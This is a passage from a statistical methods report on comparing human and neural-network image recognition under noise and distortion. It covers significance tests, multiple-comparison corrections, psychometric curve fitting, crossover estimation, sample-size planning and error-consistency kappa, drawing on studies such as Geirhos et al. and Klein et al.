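Which side leads depends on the network and its fine-tuning. According to Steyvers and colleagues, some fine-tuned versions of VGG-19 and DenseNet161 beat people at high noise. They single out AlexNet for its low baseline performance. Networks with one full pass of fine-tuning trailed people on average at 80 degrees of noise, but most led at 125.

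Kerrigan and colleagues give a standard deviation with each error rate, such as ±0.48 points for people at 80 degrees. They calculated it from 25 random splits of the data into fitting and testing sets. Every split used the same people's answers and the same networks, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the error rates would vary with other people or other networks.

A rough standard error for new images is easy to work out. At 80 degrees, people led VGG-19 by 1.1 points. If the two sides' errors are unrelated, and each image counts as one observation, the standard error of the gap is at most:

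√((0.900 × 0.100 + 0.889 × 0.111) / 1,200) = 0.0125, or 1.25 points

That lead could easily be chance. The choice of how to process the human answers can make about as much difference. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) uses the same data set but reports human accuracy of 76.0% at 110 degrees, a point lower than the figure in the table.

At 125 degrees, VGG-19 led by 17.7 points, and the same formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points. The lead is also too large to be explained by which people were tested. Each person saw about 50 images at each level. Even if people's accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 145 people would have a standard error of only 1.2 points.

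The new people would still have to resemble those in the study, whom Steyvers and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) argues that participants in this study and a later one are plausibly exchangeable, meaning that either group could stand in for the other, because both did the same task on the same images and came from comparable populations. That argument is reasonable for two groups of online workers, but it would not cover trained staff who look at poor-quality images every day.

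New images have to resemble the old ones too. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, used pilot tests to pick 80 varied but challenging photographs from the 1,200 and showed them at the two highest noise levels. In one group, people's first answers were right 46.8% of the time and VGG-19 was right 85% of the time, a machine lead of 38 points. In the table above, VGG-19's average lead at those two levels is less than 13 points. Choosing images that people found hard probably accounts for much of the difference. A small p-value would not reveal this, because it is calculated as if the images were a fair sample.

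Almog mainly compared two groups of people, and his analysis shows how to handle repeated answers. Each person judged 50 images, so he clustered standard errors by participant to avoid treating one person's answers as independent. He also gave every image its own baseline so that differences in difficulty would not distort the comparison.

### A test with five networks

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested the human lead at 80 degrees in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. They used the five networks with one pass of fine-tuning and reported t(4) = −4.77, p < 0.01.

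The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom. Four degrees of freedom fit five networks, so this was almost certainly a one-sample t-test of the five networks' accuracies against a single human average. Using people as the units would have given 144 degrees of freedom, and using images would have given 1,199. The paper's comparison of people with three language models has two degrees of freedom, which is consistent with the same kind of test.

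Dividing 4.77 by √5 gives 2.1, so the networks fell short of people by an average of 2.1 times the standard deviation among the networks. This result is evidence about the average of networks like these five. It doesn't account for how the gap might vary with new people or new images, even though the data include 145 people and 1,200 photographs.

It is unclear what population the five networks represent. Steyvers and colleagues didn't sample them at random but chose well-known designs to get a range of performance levels, and all five were trained on ImageNet. The result therefore can't support a claim that people beat machines in general at this noise level, least of all web-scale models. It also concerns the average network, whereas someone choosing software would use the best one, which might be only a point behind people on Kerrigan and colleagues' figures.

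The p-value for t(4) = −4.77 is correct whether the test was one-sided or two-sided, because the one-sided value is 0.004 and the two-sided value is 0.009, both below 0.01. Some of the paper's other p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in one chosen direction. For example, a t of 0.29 with 26 degrees of freedom gives 0.77 in a two-sided test, but Yáñez and colleagues report 0.39.

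The paper states that most machines outperform humans at 125 degrees but gives no matching t-test. Five networks might not have been enough for a significant result, even with large leads. Suppose four networks led people by 18, 17, 13 and 12 points and the fifth trailed by 10. The average lead would be 10 points, but the weak network would widen the spread enough to bring t down to 1.95, with p about 0.12. These leads are invented, but the set includes AlexNet, so one of the five could realistically be very weak.

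The copying problem also affects the paper's error bars, which come from a binomial formula. Each accuracy at 125 degrees is an average over 7,239 evaluations, but there are only 1,200 images at that level, so each network's answer to an image appears about six times. For a network with 78% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 points if the formula uses 7,239 evaluations and 1.2 points if it uses 1,200 images.

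### Four on each side

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, compared 20 people with a ResNet-50 on 800 images in which they had suppressed shape, texture or colour. Each image had five versions, including the original, and each person saw only one of them. The researchers report paired t-tests with four observations per group.

| What was suppressed | People | ResNet-50 | Gap in points | t |
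|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 13.3 | 24.76 |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 48.7 | 48.16 |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 18.4 | 79.65 |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 7.5 | 17.38 |

All four p-values are below 0.001. The percentages are labeled "accuracies", but they equal the relative accuracies given elsewhere in the paper (accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals).

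Twenty people divided among five versions give four complete sets of human answers, so each of the four human observations may combine five people. Burgert and colleagues don't say what they paired these observations with. Pairing makes sense when both members of a pair share something, such as the same images. If the four machine scores came from separate training runs, there would be no natural reason to match a particular run with a particular set of people, and a different matching would change t.

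Texture has a much larger t-value than local shape, although its gap is less than half as wide. In a paired t-test, t is the average difference divided by its standard error, so it also depends on how consistent the differences are. The four texture differences had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, compared with 2 points for local shape. Cohen's d, the reported effect size, is exactly half of t in every row, so its values of 9 to 40 also depend on consistency. The gaps in percentage points are easier to interpret.

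Such large gaps would probably remain in a better-matched test, but their size also depends on the scoring rule. The main analysis counted a machine as right only if it gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. Accepting the most probable category instead raised ResNet-50's score under local-shape suppression from 27.6% to 36.1%. A p-value calculated under one scoring rule accounts for chance variation but not for the choice of rule.

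Yáñez and colleagues compared five network designs with one human average, so their results give some evidence about other networks of that kind. The results from Burgert and colleagues give some evidence about other people, because they compared several sets of human answers with one network design.

### When a difference is not significant

In the invented example, the t-test on five people gave p = 0.15, which does not show that people and the machine were equally accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the human lead runs from −2.1 to 10.1 points, so the machine could be slightly better or people could be much better. Testing fewer people makes a real difference harder to detect, so a non-significant result from a small sample is not proof of equality.

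An equivalence test can support a claim that two classifiers are nearly equal in accuracy. It requires a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Researchers should base the margin on practical consequences. For example, if a camera takes 1,000 pictures a day, a 3-point difference means 30 more mistakes a day. They should also set the margin before anyone sees the results, because a large enough margin would make almost any two classifiers count as equivalent.

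The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one for whether the lead is above −3 points and the other for whether it is below +3. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that the lead is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −3 and +3.

In the invented results below, people lead by exactly one point each time, and the unit is the image.

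| Images | Right for people only | Right for machine only | McNemar p-value | 90% interval for the lead | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17 | 15 | 0.72 | −3.7 to 5.7 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 170 | 150 | 0.26 | −0.5 to 2.5 | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1,700 | 1,500 | 0.0004 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes |

The first result is inconclusive, since it shows neither a difference nor equivalence. The second supports equivalence. In the third, people are significantly better, but by too little to matter under the chosen margin.

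At the lowest noise level of ImageNet-16H, humans lead VGG-19 by 1.1 points, with a standard error of 1.25 points. The 90% interval for the lead runs from about −1.0 to 3.2 points, which would establish equivalence within 5 points but not quite within 3. That conclusion would extend only to new images. Extending it to new people would mean including the variation between them, which would widen the interval.

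## Comparing the two sides across many distortion levels

Most studies measure accuracy at five to ten levels of each distortion. Running a separate test at every level produces false leads, because at the 5% threshold a test shows a lead about one time in twenty when neither side is better. LAION-C has six distortions at five levels each. If people and a machine were equally accurate throughout, thirty tests would produce 1.5 false leads on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false lead would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

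In practice the tests are related, because the same people and often the same photographs appear at several distortion levels. This affects the chance of getting at least one false positive, but not the average number of false positives.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm improved on it in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (1979) by relaxing the threshold after each significant result. The table shows both methods, and a third, applied to invented p-values for four noise levels.

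| p-value, smallest first | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | False discovery rate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.016 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| 0.04 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| 0.30 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Holm's procedure checks p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its threshold. Here 0.003 passes, 0.016 passes narrowly, and 0.04 fails, so two leads remain significant. Only one would be significant with Bonferroni, and three would be with no correction.

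To see why the procedure works, suppose that neither side is really better at k of the n levels. The chance that any of those k tests gives a p-value at or below α/k is at most k × α/k = α. If none does, the procedure can't declare a false lead, because at most n − k other tests come before the first of the k, so the threshold there is at most α/k and the p-value is above it. This holds even when the tests are related, as they are here.

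Holm's procedure never finds fewer significant differences than Bonferroni's, and it can find noticeably more. In Holm's example of ten tests, four effects were absent, four were very large and two were moderate. Bonferroni's procedure detected both moderate effects with probability 0.439, compared with 0.565 for Holm's. This advantage doesn't extend to confidence intervals. A researcher who plots an interval at each of four distortion levels, and wants all four to contain the true values 95% of the time, still needs Bonferroni's wider 98.75% intervals.

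The method in the last column of the table controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared leads that are false. The usual procedure, Benjamini-Hochberg, finds the largest p-value within its threshold and declares a lead for it and for all smaller ones. Here it keeps the same two leads. If the third p-value were 0.03 instead of 0.04, it would keep three, while Holm's procedure would still keep two.

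Holm's method keeps the chance of declaring even one false lead below 5%, whereas controlling the false discovery rate at 5% allows about two false leads in every forty declared. Xu and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate at 1% when they compared 65 distorted conditions with undistorted images. They declared 58 differences, so fewer than one should be false on average. Controlling the false discovery rate is sensible for a survey of many conditions, while Holm's method suits a study with a few levels, where somebody may act on each lead.

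### When the lead itself changes

Suppose people lead by 3 points at level 2 and by 6 points at level 3, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. The p-values for the two leads are 0.23 and 0.016. The lead grows by 3 points between the levels. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of that change is √2 × 2.5 = 3.5 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.40. The results are therefore little evidence that the lead grows between the two levels, even though only the lead at level 3 is significant at the 0.05 threshold.

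Gelman and Stern (2006) named this mistake in the title of their paper, *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. It can also occur when the p-values are far apart. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of 0.2 and 0.005, which correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If these estimates came from two identical experiments, their difference would be only about 1.1 times its standard error.

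The correct test is for a change in the gap between levels, which statisticians call an interaction between side and level. An interaction means that distortion affects people and machines by different amounts. The same side can still lead at every level, as when people lead by 3 points at one level and by 20 at the next. To show that the lead switches sides, a researcher also needs evidence that the gap has opposite signs at two levels.

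Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale used to measure accuracy. Suppose the machine's log-odds of being right are always 0.8 higher than a person's. When the person scores 50%, the machine scores 69%, a gap of 19 points. When the person scores 95%, the machine scores 97.7%, a gap of less than 3 points. There is an interaction in percentage points but none in log-odds. A change of lead doesn't depend on the scale, because whichever side has the higher accuracy also has the higher log-odds.

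### A model with side and level

A mixed-effects logistic model uses every answer at every level at once:

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁ × side + β₂ × level + β₃ × side × level + u + v

Side is 0 for a person and 1 for the machine. The random effects are u, how much better or worse than average a particular person is, and v, how easy a particular image is. The model treats each set of effects as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width, so the conclusions can extend to new people and new images.

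The invented accuracies in the report's first table can supply rough coefficients. Numbering the four noise levels from 0 to 3 and fitting a straight line to each side's log-odds gives:

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | 2.0 | A person's log-odds on clear images, or 88% accuracy |
| β₁ | 1.1 | The machine's advantage on clear images, where its odds of being right are 3 times a person's |
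| β₂ | −0.9 | Each step in noise multiplies a person's odds by 0.41 |
| β₃ | −0.6 | Each step multiplies the machine's odds by a further 0.55 |

The interaction is β₃. If its standard error were 0.2, it would be three standard errors from zero, which would be good evidence that noise hurts the machine more than it hurts people.

β₁ is the machine's advantage at level 0 only, but researchers can easily misread it as the overall advantage. If level 0 meant moderate noise instead of no noise, β₁ would be 1.1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.1, and the machine would seem slightly worse, even though the data and β₃ would be the same.

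The model may need more random effects than these. People can differ in how quickly their accuracy falls as well as in how accurate they are at the start, and leaving out a slope for each person when they do can make β₃ look more certain than it is. *Speed Overestimation of the Moving Away Object*, a study of how people judge speed, uses a model with the same four fixed coefficients and gives each person their own slope and starting point. Each image may also need separate effects for people and machines, because a photograph that is hard for people may be easy for a machine.

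A single network has no u, since there is no group of machines for it to vary within, but a study with many networks can give them their own random effect. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) did this in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, where each observation was a pair of one person and one machine. Each person and each machine appeared in many pairs, so the pairs were not independent. The researchers refitted their correlations with random effects for people and machines, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole participants 10,000 times. The estimates changed by no more than 0.02.

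### A curve for each side

Straight lines in log-odds have a serious defect here. They head towards 0% accuracy under strong distortion, but guessing keeps real accuracy near 1 in 16. A psychometric function, the standard curve for relating performance to the strength of a stimulus, includes this floor. For accuracy that falls with distortion level x, it can take the form:

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + exp(s × (x − m)))

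The table gives values that come within three points of every accuracy in the invented example, with x as the noise width.

| Parameter | What it sets | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess rate, γ | The floor under strong distortion | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Lapse rate, λ | The errors that remain however mild the distortion | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Threshold, m | The level at which accuracy is halfway between ceiling and floor | 0.235 | 0.20 |
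| Slope, s | How sharply accuracy falls around the threshold | 16 | 17 |

With n possible answers, researchers usually set the guess rate to 1/n, though *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) notes that the term is a bit of a misnomer, because some theories hold that people never truly guess. The lowest accuracy can be higher than 1/n if the distortion leaves a clue to the answer. People scored above chance even with completely random phases, so researchers fitting a curve for phase noise should not assume that accuracy falls to 1/16.

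The lapse rate originally stood for moments of inattention, such as a blink or a wrong click. Leaving it out can badly distort the other parameters. If the curve has to reach 100% on easy images, a few careless errors there can make the whole slope shallower. *Towards Metamerism via Foveated Style Transfer* (2017) therefore includes a lapse rate but limits it to between 0 and 0.06, following an established recommendation.

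Capping the lapse rate at 0.06 would be a mistake in a study of object recognition, because the rate has to cover hard photographs as well as inattention. Students in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* got 11.5% of undistorted colour photographs wrong, mostly because some photographs are hard to name in a fifth of a second. With the cap, these errors would shift the estimated threshold and slope.

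Thresholds need similar care because they can mark different accuracies for the two sides. *Learning to Observe* (Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams, 2019) puts the threshold midway between chance and perfect performance, which is 75% with two possible answers and would be 53% with sixteen. The m in the formula is instead midway between chance and each side's own ceiling, so in the example it corresponds to 47% accuracy for people and 52% for the machine. It is fairer to compare the noise widths at which both sides reach the same accuracy. At 50%, these are about 0.22 for people and 0.21 for the machine, which are closer together than the two values of m.

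Researchers can also compare the shapes of the curves. *SATBench* (2022) fitted the same kind of curve to people and networks, but with response time instead of distortion on the horizontal axis. People's curves were about equally gradual under every amount of noise and blur, and no network matched this closely. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) summarises people and 18 networks by the slope and curvature of a different curve, which shows the trade-off between how much information a set of answers carries and how many errors it contains. Such summaries avoid testing level by level, but they don't show which side is more accurate at a given level.

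### The crossover level and its uncertainty

The two fitted curves cross at a noise width of 0.15, where both sides score about 70.5%. Drawing straight lines between the invented accuracies put the crossing at 0.14, and the logistic model puts it at 1.1/0.6 = 1.83 steps, or a width of 0.18. All three estimates come from the same eight accuracies. The logistic estimate is probably the least reliable, because the model leaves out the floor and the ceilings.

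The two-way bootstrap, which resamples both people and images, can also give a confidence interval for the crossover. Each round keeps all the distorted versions of a photograph together, fits separate curves to the human and machine results, and records the distortion level where the curves cross instead of the size of the lead.

The interval for the crossover is often wide. At a noise width of 0.15, the machine's accuracy falls by 33 points per 0.1 of noise and people's by 21, so the gap changes by only 12. If the gap has a standard error of 3 points, the crossover has a standard error of roughly 3/12 × 0.1 = 0.025. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.10 to 0.20, which is the whole distance between two tested levels. Curves that cross at a small angle always give an imprecise crossover, and the best remedy is to test more images near the crossing.

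A simpler method is to fit each person's answers separately and then resample the results. Dolhasz and colleagues showed each photograph to about six people, fitted a curve to each person's answers, and resampled the resulting thresholds 1,000 times to get an interval for the average. *Integration of auditory and tactile inputs to localize haptic stimuli* criticizes separate fits for treating each estimated threshold as a single exact observation. This matters most when some people gave many more answers than others, because a poorly measured threshold then counts as much as a well measured one. Fitting everyone in a single model, or refitting the curves in each bootstrap round, avoids this problem.

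Some curves never cross. On eidolons, people were more accurate than the early networks at every level where there was a clear difference. The curves met only at chance accuracy, where both sides were guessing, which doesn't count as a crossover. Fitted curves may still cross there by a fraction of a percentage point, so a reported crossing should be at a level where both sides are clearly above chance.

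Two curves of the form above with the same floor can cross at most twice. If the side with the higher ceiling also has the steeper slope, as in the earlier example, they cross exactly once. If it has the shallower slope, they generally cross twice or not at all. Suppose the machine has a lapse rate of 0.02, a threshold of 0.22 and a slope of 12, while people have a lapse rate of 0.12, a threshold of 0.25 and a slope of 20. The machine leads below a width of 0.06, people lead from 0.06 to 0.27, and the machine leads again above 0.27. Some crossings may fall outside the tested range, or at a negative distortion level, which has no meaning.

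A logistic model with a single β₃ allows only one crossing, so it would misrepresent this case. The estimate of β₃ could even be near zero although the lead changes twice. Treating the levels as separate categories, each with its own interaction term, avoids the problem but requires more coefficients.

The bootstrap needs similar caution. If the curves cross in only 90% of the rounds, dropping the other 10% would hide the doubt about whether they cross at all. The researcher should report how often the curves failed to cross.

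### Machines as simulated participants

Researchers who fit a curve to each person may want to do the same for a machine, but one network gives only one set of answers. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by creating simulated participants. They generated 300 pictures that blend a duck with a rabbit in five proportions, asked 19 people which animal they saw, and tested eight networks trained on ImageNet on the same pictures. The curves show the share of "rabbit" answers, not accuracy, and the threshold is the blend at which the two answers are equally common.

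For each picture, Hu and colleagues converted a network's output into a probability of "rabbit" and used it to draw one random answer. A set of 300 such answers made up one simulated participant. They simulated 19 participants for each network, fitted a curve to each participant's answers, and averaged the results.

The 19 people differ because they have different eyes, habits and experience, while the 19 simulated participants differ only through the random draws. Simulating 1,900 participants would shrink the network's confidence interval to a tenth of its width without adding any information about the network, much as copying a machine's answers would in a single-level test.

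The main result holds despite this objection. At a middle setting of the image generator, people's threshold was 0.020 from an equal blend, in the direction of "rabbit", with a confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.036. ResNet-50's threshold was 0.081 from an equal blend. Treated as a fixed number with no interval, that is well outside the human confidence interval. The conclusion applies only to these pictures, since there were just ten for each blend and setting.

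The slopes are harder to trust. Many of the reported confidence intervals do not contain their own estimates. For example, one human slope is 6.20, with an interval from 4.385 to 5.886. Drawing simulated participants' answers at random from a network's probabilities also changes the slope. If a network gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.6 for every picture at some blend, its most probable answer would always be "rabbit", but a simulated participant would choose it only 60% of the time.

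Drawing a network's answers at random from its output probabilities would bias the results more in a study of distorted photographs. A network that gives the correct category a probability of 0.6 is right under the usual scoring, but would be wrong in 40% of the draws. Its accuracy would drop most where it is right but unsure, and the crossover could move or disappear. It is better to fit one curve to the network's actual answers and resample the images. If the claim is about networks in general, separately trained networks can serve as the machine participants.

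### Choosing the best performers

Li and colleagues plot the best human score and the best model score at each level of each distortion. They chose the best scores because some older models would have lowered the models' average. But luck inflates both top scores, and it inflates the human score more than the model score.

Each person saw about 60 images at each level of a distortion. If the roughly six people who saw that distortion all had a true accuracy of 50%, the best of them would score about 58% on average. If all 58 models had a true accuracy of 50%, the best would score less than 52%, because each model classified 4,368 images per level. In the real data, chance raises the best score by less than this for both people and models, because some really are better than others.

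Picking the best performer separately at each distortion level can also combine different people's scores into one curve. One person may supply the first two points and another the rest, and the same can happen with the models. An operator therefore can't use the point where two such curves cross to decide when to switch from a particular machine to a particular person.

The remedy is to choose the best person and the best model on one set of images and test them on another. A researcher could split the photographs in half, choose the winners by their average accuracy across all distortion levels in one half, and plot both accuracy curves from the other half. All versions of a photograph must stay in the same half. If six people are equally good at 50%, the winner on 30 images will score about 62% on those images but only 50%, on average, on the next 30. Swapping the halves and averaging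 the results uses all the data, although each half may produce a different winner.

### How many images a study needs

A study can also miss a real lead because it has too few images. For a paired test, the number needed depends on the lead δ and on the disagreement rate d, the share of images on which exactly one side is right:

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a lead of that size.

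| Disagreement rate | Images for a 5-point lead | Images for a 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 | 870 |
| 22% | 689 | 1,917 |
| 30% | 940 | 2,614 |

In the single-level example, the vote and the machine disagreed on 22% of images. At that rate, a study would need about 690 images to detect a five-point lead, far more than the 200 in that example. Testing four levels with Holm's procedure raises the number to about 980 per level if the lead has to pass the strictest threshold. Detecting a five-point change in the lead between two levels takes about twice as many images at each level as detecting a five-point lead at a single level.

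Li and colleagues say they chose 273 photographs per category so that a 3% difference between models would be statistically significant. They don't name the test, but the figure matches a standard calculation for an unpaired test of two accuracies near 50%, with a 5% significance threshold and 80% power. That test needs 4,361 images, which is 273 in each of sixteen categories after rounding up. Since all the models classify the same images, a paired test would usually need fewer, and less than half as many at a disagreement rate of 22%.

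The human comparison in the same study is much less precise. The study collected 11,400 human answers, or 380 for each combination of distortion and level, each on a different image. If people and a model disagree on 35% of the images, a paired test has 80% power only when the gap between them is about 8.5 points or more. LAION-C can therefore distinguish two models that differ by 3 points at a given level, but it could easily miss a 5-point gap between people and a model.

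That calculation covers only new images. Showing that a lead holds for new people also requires testing enough people. Suppose people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. If each person saw enough images to make sampling error negligible, about 10 people would be enough to detect a five-point lead over a fixed machine score. With 60 images per person, sampling error raises the standard deviation of the observed accuracies to about 8 points, and the study would need about 23 people.

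## Whether people and machines fail on the same images

A person and a machine can have identical accuracy curves and still misclassify different images. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure called error consistency to detect this. This is how much more often two classifiers are both right or both wrong on the same images than their accuracies alone would predict. It is based on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters.

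### Error consistency

Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 images correctly and a machine labels 90 of the same images correctly.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two sides agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 80 images, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Some of that agreement would occur even if their errors were unrelated. Both would then be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, for an expected agreement of 0.74. Kappa is the excess over that figure, as a share of the largest possible excess:

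κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23

A kappa of 1 means people and machines are right and wrong on exactly the same images. At 0, their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and below 0, they overlap less than that.

Kappa can't reach 1 when the person and the machine have different accuracies. Here their accuracies differ by ten points, so they must disagree on at least ten images. Agreement therefore can't exceed 0.90, and kappa can't exceed 0.16/0.26 = 0.62. Kappa would reach that maximum if the person also missed all ten images the machine missed. If they never missed the same image, kappa would be −0.15.

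Kappa is also uninformative when either side makes no errors. It is 0 if only one side makes errors and undefined if neither does. A kappa of 0 can therefore mean that the two sides' errors are unrelated or that one side made none.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann wanted to know whether people and networks recognise objects in the same way. They argue that two systems using the same strategy will tend to fail on the same images. Failing on the same images doesn't prove that they share a strategy, though, since different strategies can lead to the same answers, just as two sorting algorithms can put a list in the same order by different steps.

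### Misclassification agreement

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong label each side gives. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and the machine calls it a truck, that counts as agreement because both are wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore also use misclassification agreement, which measures whether the wrong labels match. They calculate kappa for the labels on only the images that both sides got wrong.

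With 1,000 images in the same proportions as the table, both sides would be wrong on the same 50. Suppose they give the same wrong label on 20 of these, or 40%. The share of matches expected by chance depends on how often each side uses each label. If both spread their wrong answers evenly over sixteen labels, they would match 6.25% of the time by chance, and misclassification agreement would be (0.40 − 0.0625)/(1 − 0.0625) = 0.36. If half of each side's wrong answers were "dog" and the rest were spread evenly over the other labels, they would match about 27% of the time by chance, and misclassification agreement would be only 0.18.

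This measure needs a lot of images, because only shared errors count. With the original 100 images, it would depend on five.

The two measures can differ sharply. In the human answers that Xu and colleagues analysed, people mostly recognised the same images at 5% contrast but rarely gave the same wrong label. With moderately distorted eidolon II images, they agreed less on which images were hard but often gave the same wrong label when they failed together. Apparently, some distorted images suggest a particular wrong object, while others lead people to make different guesses.

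### Kappa as a share of copied outcomes

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete way to interpret kappa. It uses a hypothetical model, not a description of the real experiments, in which a person and a machine are equally accurate. On some share of the images, the machine copies whether the person is right or wrong. On the rest, it is right or wrong at random, at its usual rate. Kappa equals the share copied, so a kappa of 0.3 is the overlap that copying on 30% of the images would produce.

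When the accuracies differ, kappa is the copied share c multiplied by a correction f:

κ = c × f, where f = (1 − p₁² − (1 − p₁)²) / (1 − p₁p₂ − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the accuracy of the side being copied, and p₂ is the accuracy of the copier. In the example, a kappa of 0.23 corresponds to a copied share of 19% if the machine copies the person (f = 0.32/0.26 = 1.23), or 33% if the person copies the machine (f = 0.18/0.26 = 0.69).

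The correction disappears when p₁ is 50%, so Klein and colleagues recommend comparing machines on images that people get right about half the time. Kappa then equals the share of human outcomes that each machine "copies", whatever the machine's accuracy. But a large accuracy gap still limits that share. If a person is 50% accurate, a machine that is 90% accurate could copy at most 20% of the person's outcomes, because half of the copied outcomes would be errors and the machine makes errors on only 10% of images.

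### How uncertain kappa is

Researchers had usually reported error consistency without a confidence interval for individual models. Klein and colleagues calculate one with a bootstrap that resamples the images and keeps the human and model outcomes for each image together.

These intervals are wide. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. According to Klein and colleagues, that is roughly the difference between people and machines in the 2021 benchmark by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues. A standard large-sample formula gives similar widths. If both sides are 75% accurate, the interval is about 0.31 wide with 160 images, 0.20 with 400 and 0.12 with 1,000. If both are 95% accurate, the interval is about 0.39 wide with 400 images, because each side makes only about 20 errors.

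Small samples can also bias the estimate when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. In some of the resampled sets, either the person or the machine then gets every image right or every image wrong. Kappa is 0 for those sets, which lowers the estimate.

Klein and colleagues also test for significance, assuming that the two sides' errors are unrelated. They repeatedly simulate two independent classifiers, with accuracies drawn from the range that fits the data, and calculate kappa each time. The p-value is the share of simulated kappas that are further from zero than the real one. Comparing people with CLIP gave a significant result for most combinations of distortion and level. The overlap in those cases is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small, and the test doesn't show whether CLIP overlaps with people more than another model does.

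One suggested rule of thumb is to use at least 1,000 images per classifier and aim for an accuracy of about 75%, and no higher than 90%. The 75% target is a compromise, because an accuracy of 50% would make kappa easier to interpret, but participants may lose motivation if they fail half the time.

### Two benchmarks with intervals added

The 2021 benchmark, model-vs-human, ranks 52 models by their error consistency with people. It averages each model's score over the people who saw a given distortion level, then over the levels of each distortion, then over the 17 image sets. Klein and colleagues repeated the whole calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the data.

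People were still more consistent with each other than the models were with people. A vision transformer trained with the CLIP method ranked highest among the models, but each model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it.

The full ranking was more stable than this might suggest. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, averaged 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones. This means about 94% of pairs kept their order. Klein and colleagues read the 0.88 as an 88% chance that a pair keeps its order, which is too low. The benchmark can distinguish models near the top from models near the bottom, but it can't reliably order models ranked close together.

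Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two models are equally consistent with people. Every model classified the same images and was compared with the same people, so much of the uncertainty is shared. Bootstrapping the difference between two models might therefore distinguish some that appear tied. But the procedure keeps the set of people fixed, so intervals meant to cover new people would be wider.

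The remaining gap is too large to be sampling noise, but it reflects differences in accuracy as well as in which images people and models find hard. Two people usually have similar accuracies, while a model and a person often don't, and this mismatch lowers the highest kappa they can reach. Klein and colleagues point out that human pairs should therefore have higher kappas whichever images they miss.

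Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, uses the same human answers for part of its score. Brain-Score doesn't store the models' answers to individual images, so Klein and colleagues simulated them with the copying model, assuming each network's accuracy was halfway between its lowest and highest possible values. A CLIP-trained vision transformer again came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. These intervals are less certain than the others because they depend on the assumed accuracies.

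### Low overlap in 2017 and 2020

Dodge and Karam reported in 2017 that people and networks made largely unrelated errors on blurred and noisy photographs of dogs. They counted how often each group mistook one breed for another, then correlated the two sets of counts. This method compares types of mistake and can't show whether people and networks missed the same photographs. It also gives unreliable results at mild distortion, because people made few mistakes there. At strong distortion, networks without fine-tuning tended to repeat one or two answers, which would by itself make their mistakes look unlike people's.

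The 2020 study by Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared the answers of sixteen networks trained on ImageNet with those of ten people, image by image. The people had classified 1,280 cue conflict images, 160 edge drawings and 160 silhouettes. In cue conflict images, an object's shape and texture belong to different categories, and the researchers counted the shape category as the correct answer.

On cue conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50. AlexNet, a much older network, scored 0.080 with people. CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the visual brain and sends signals back through its layers, scored only 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. In all three experiments, networks were more consistent with each other than people were, and the highest kappa between two networks was 0.793.

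Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. The difference in accuracy weakens that conclusion considerably. The last column below gives the highest kappa possible at the average accuracies.

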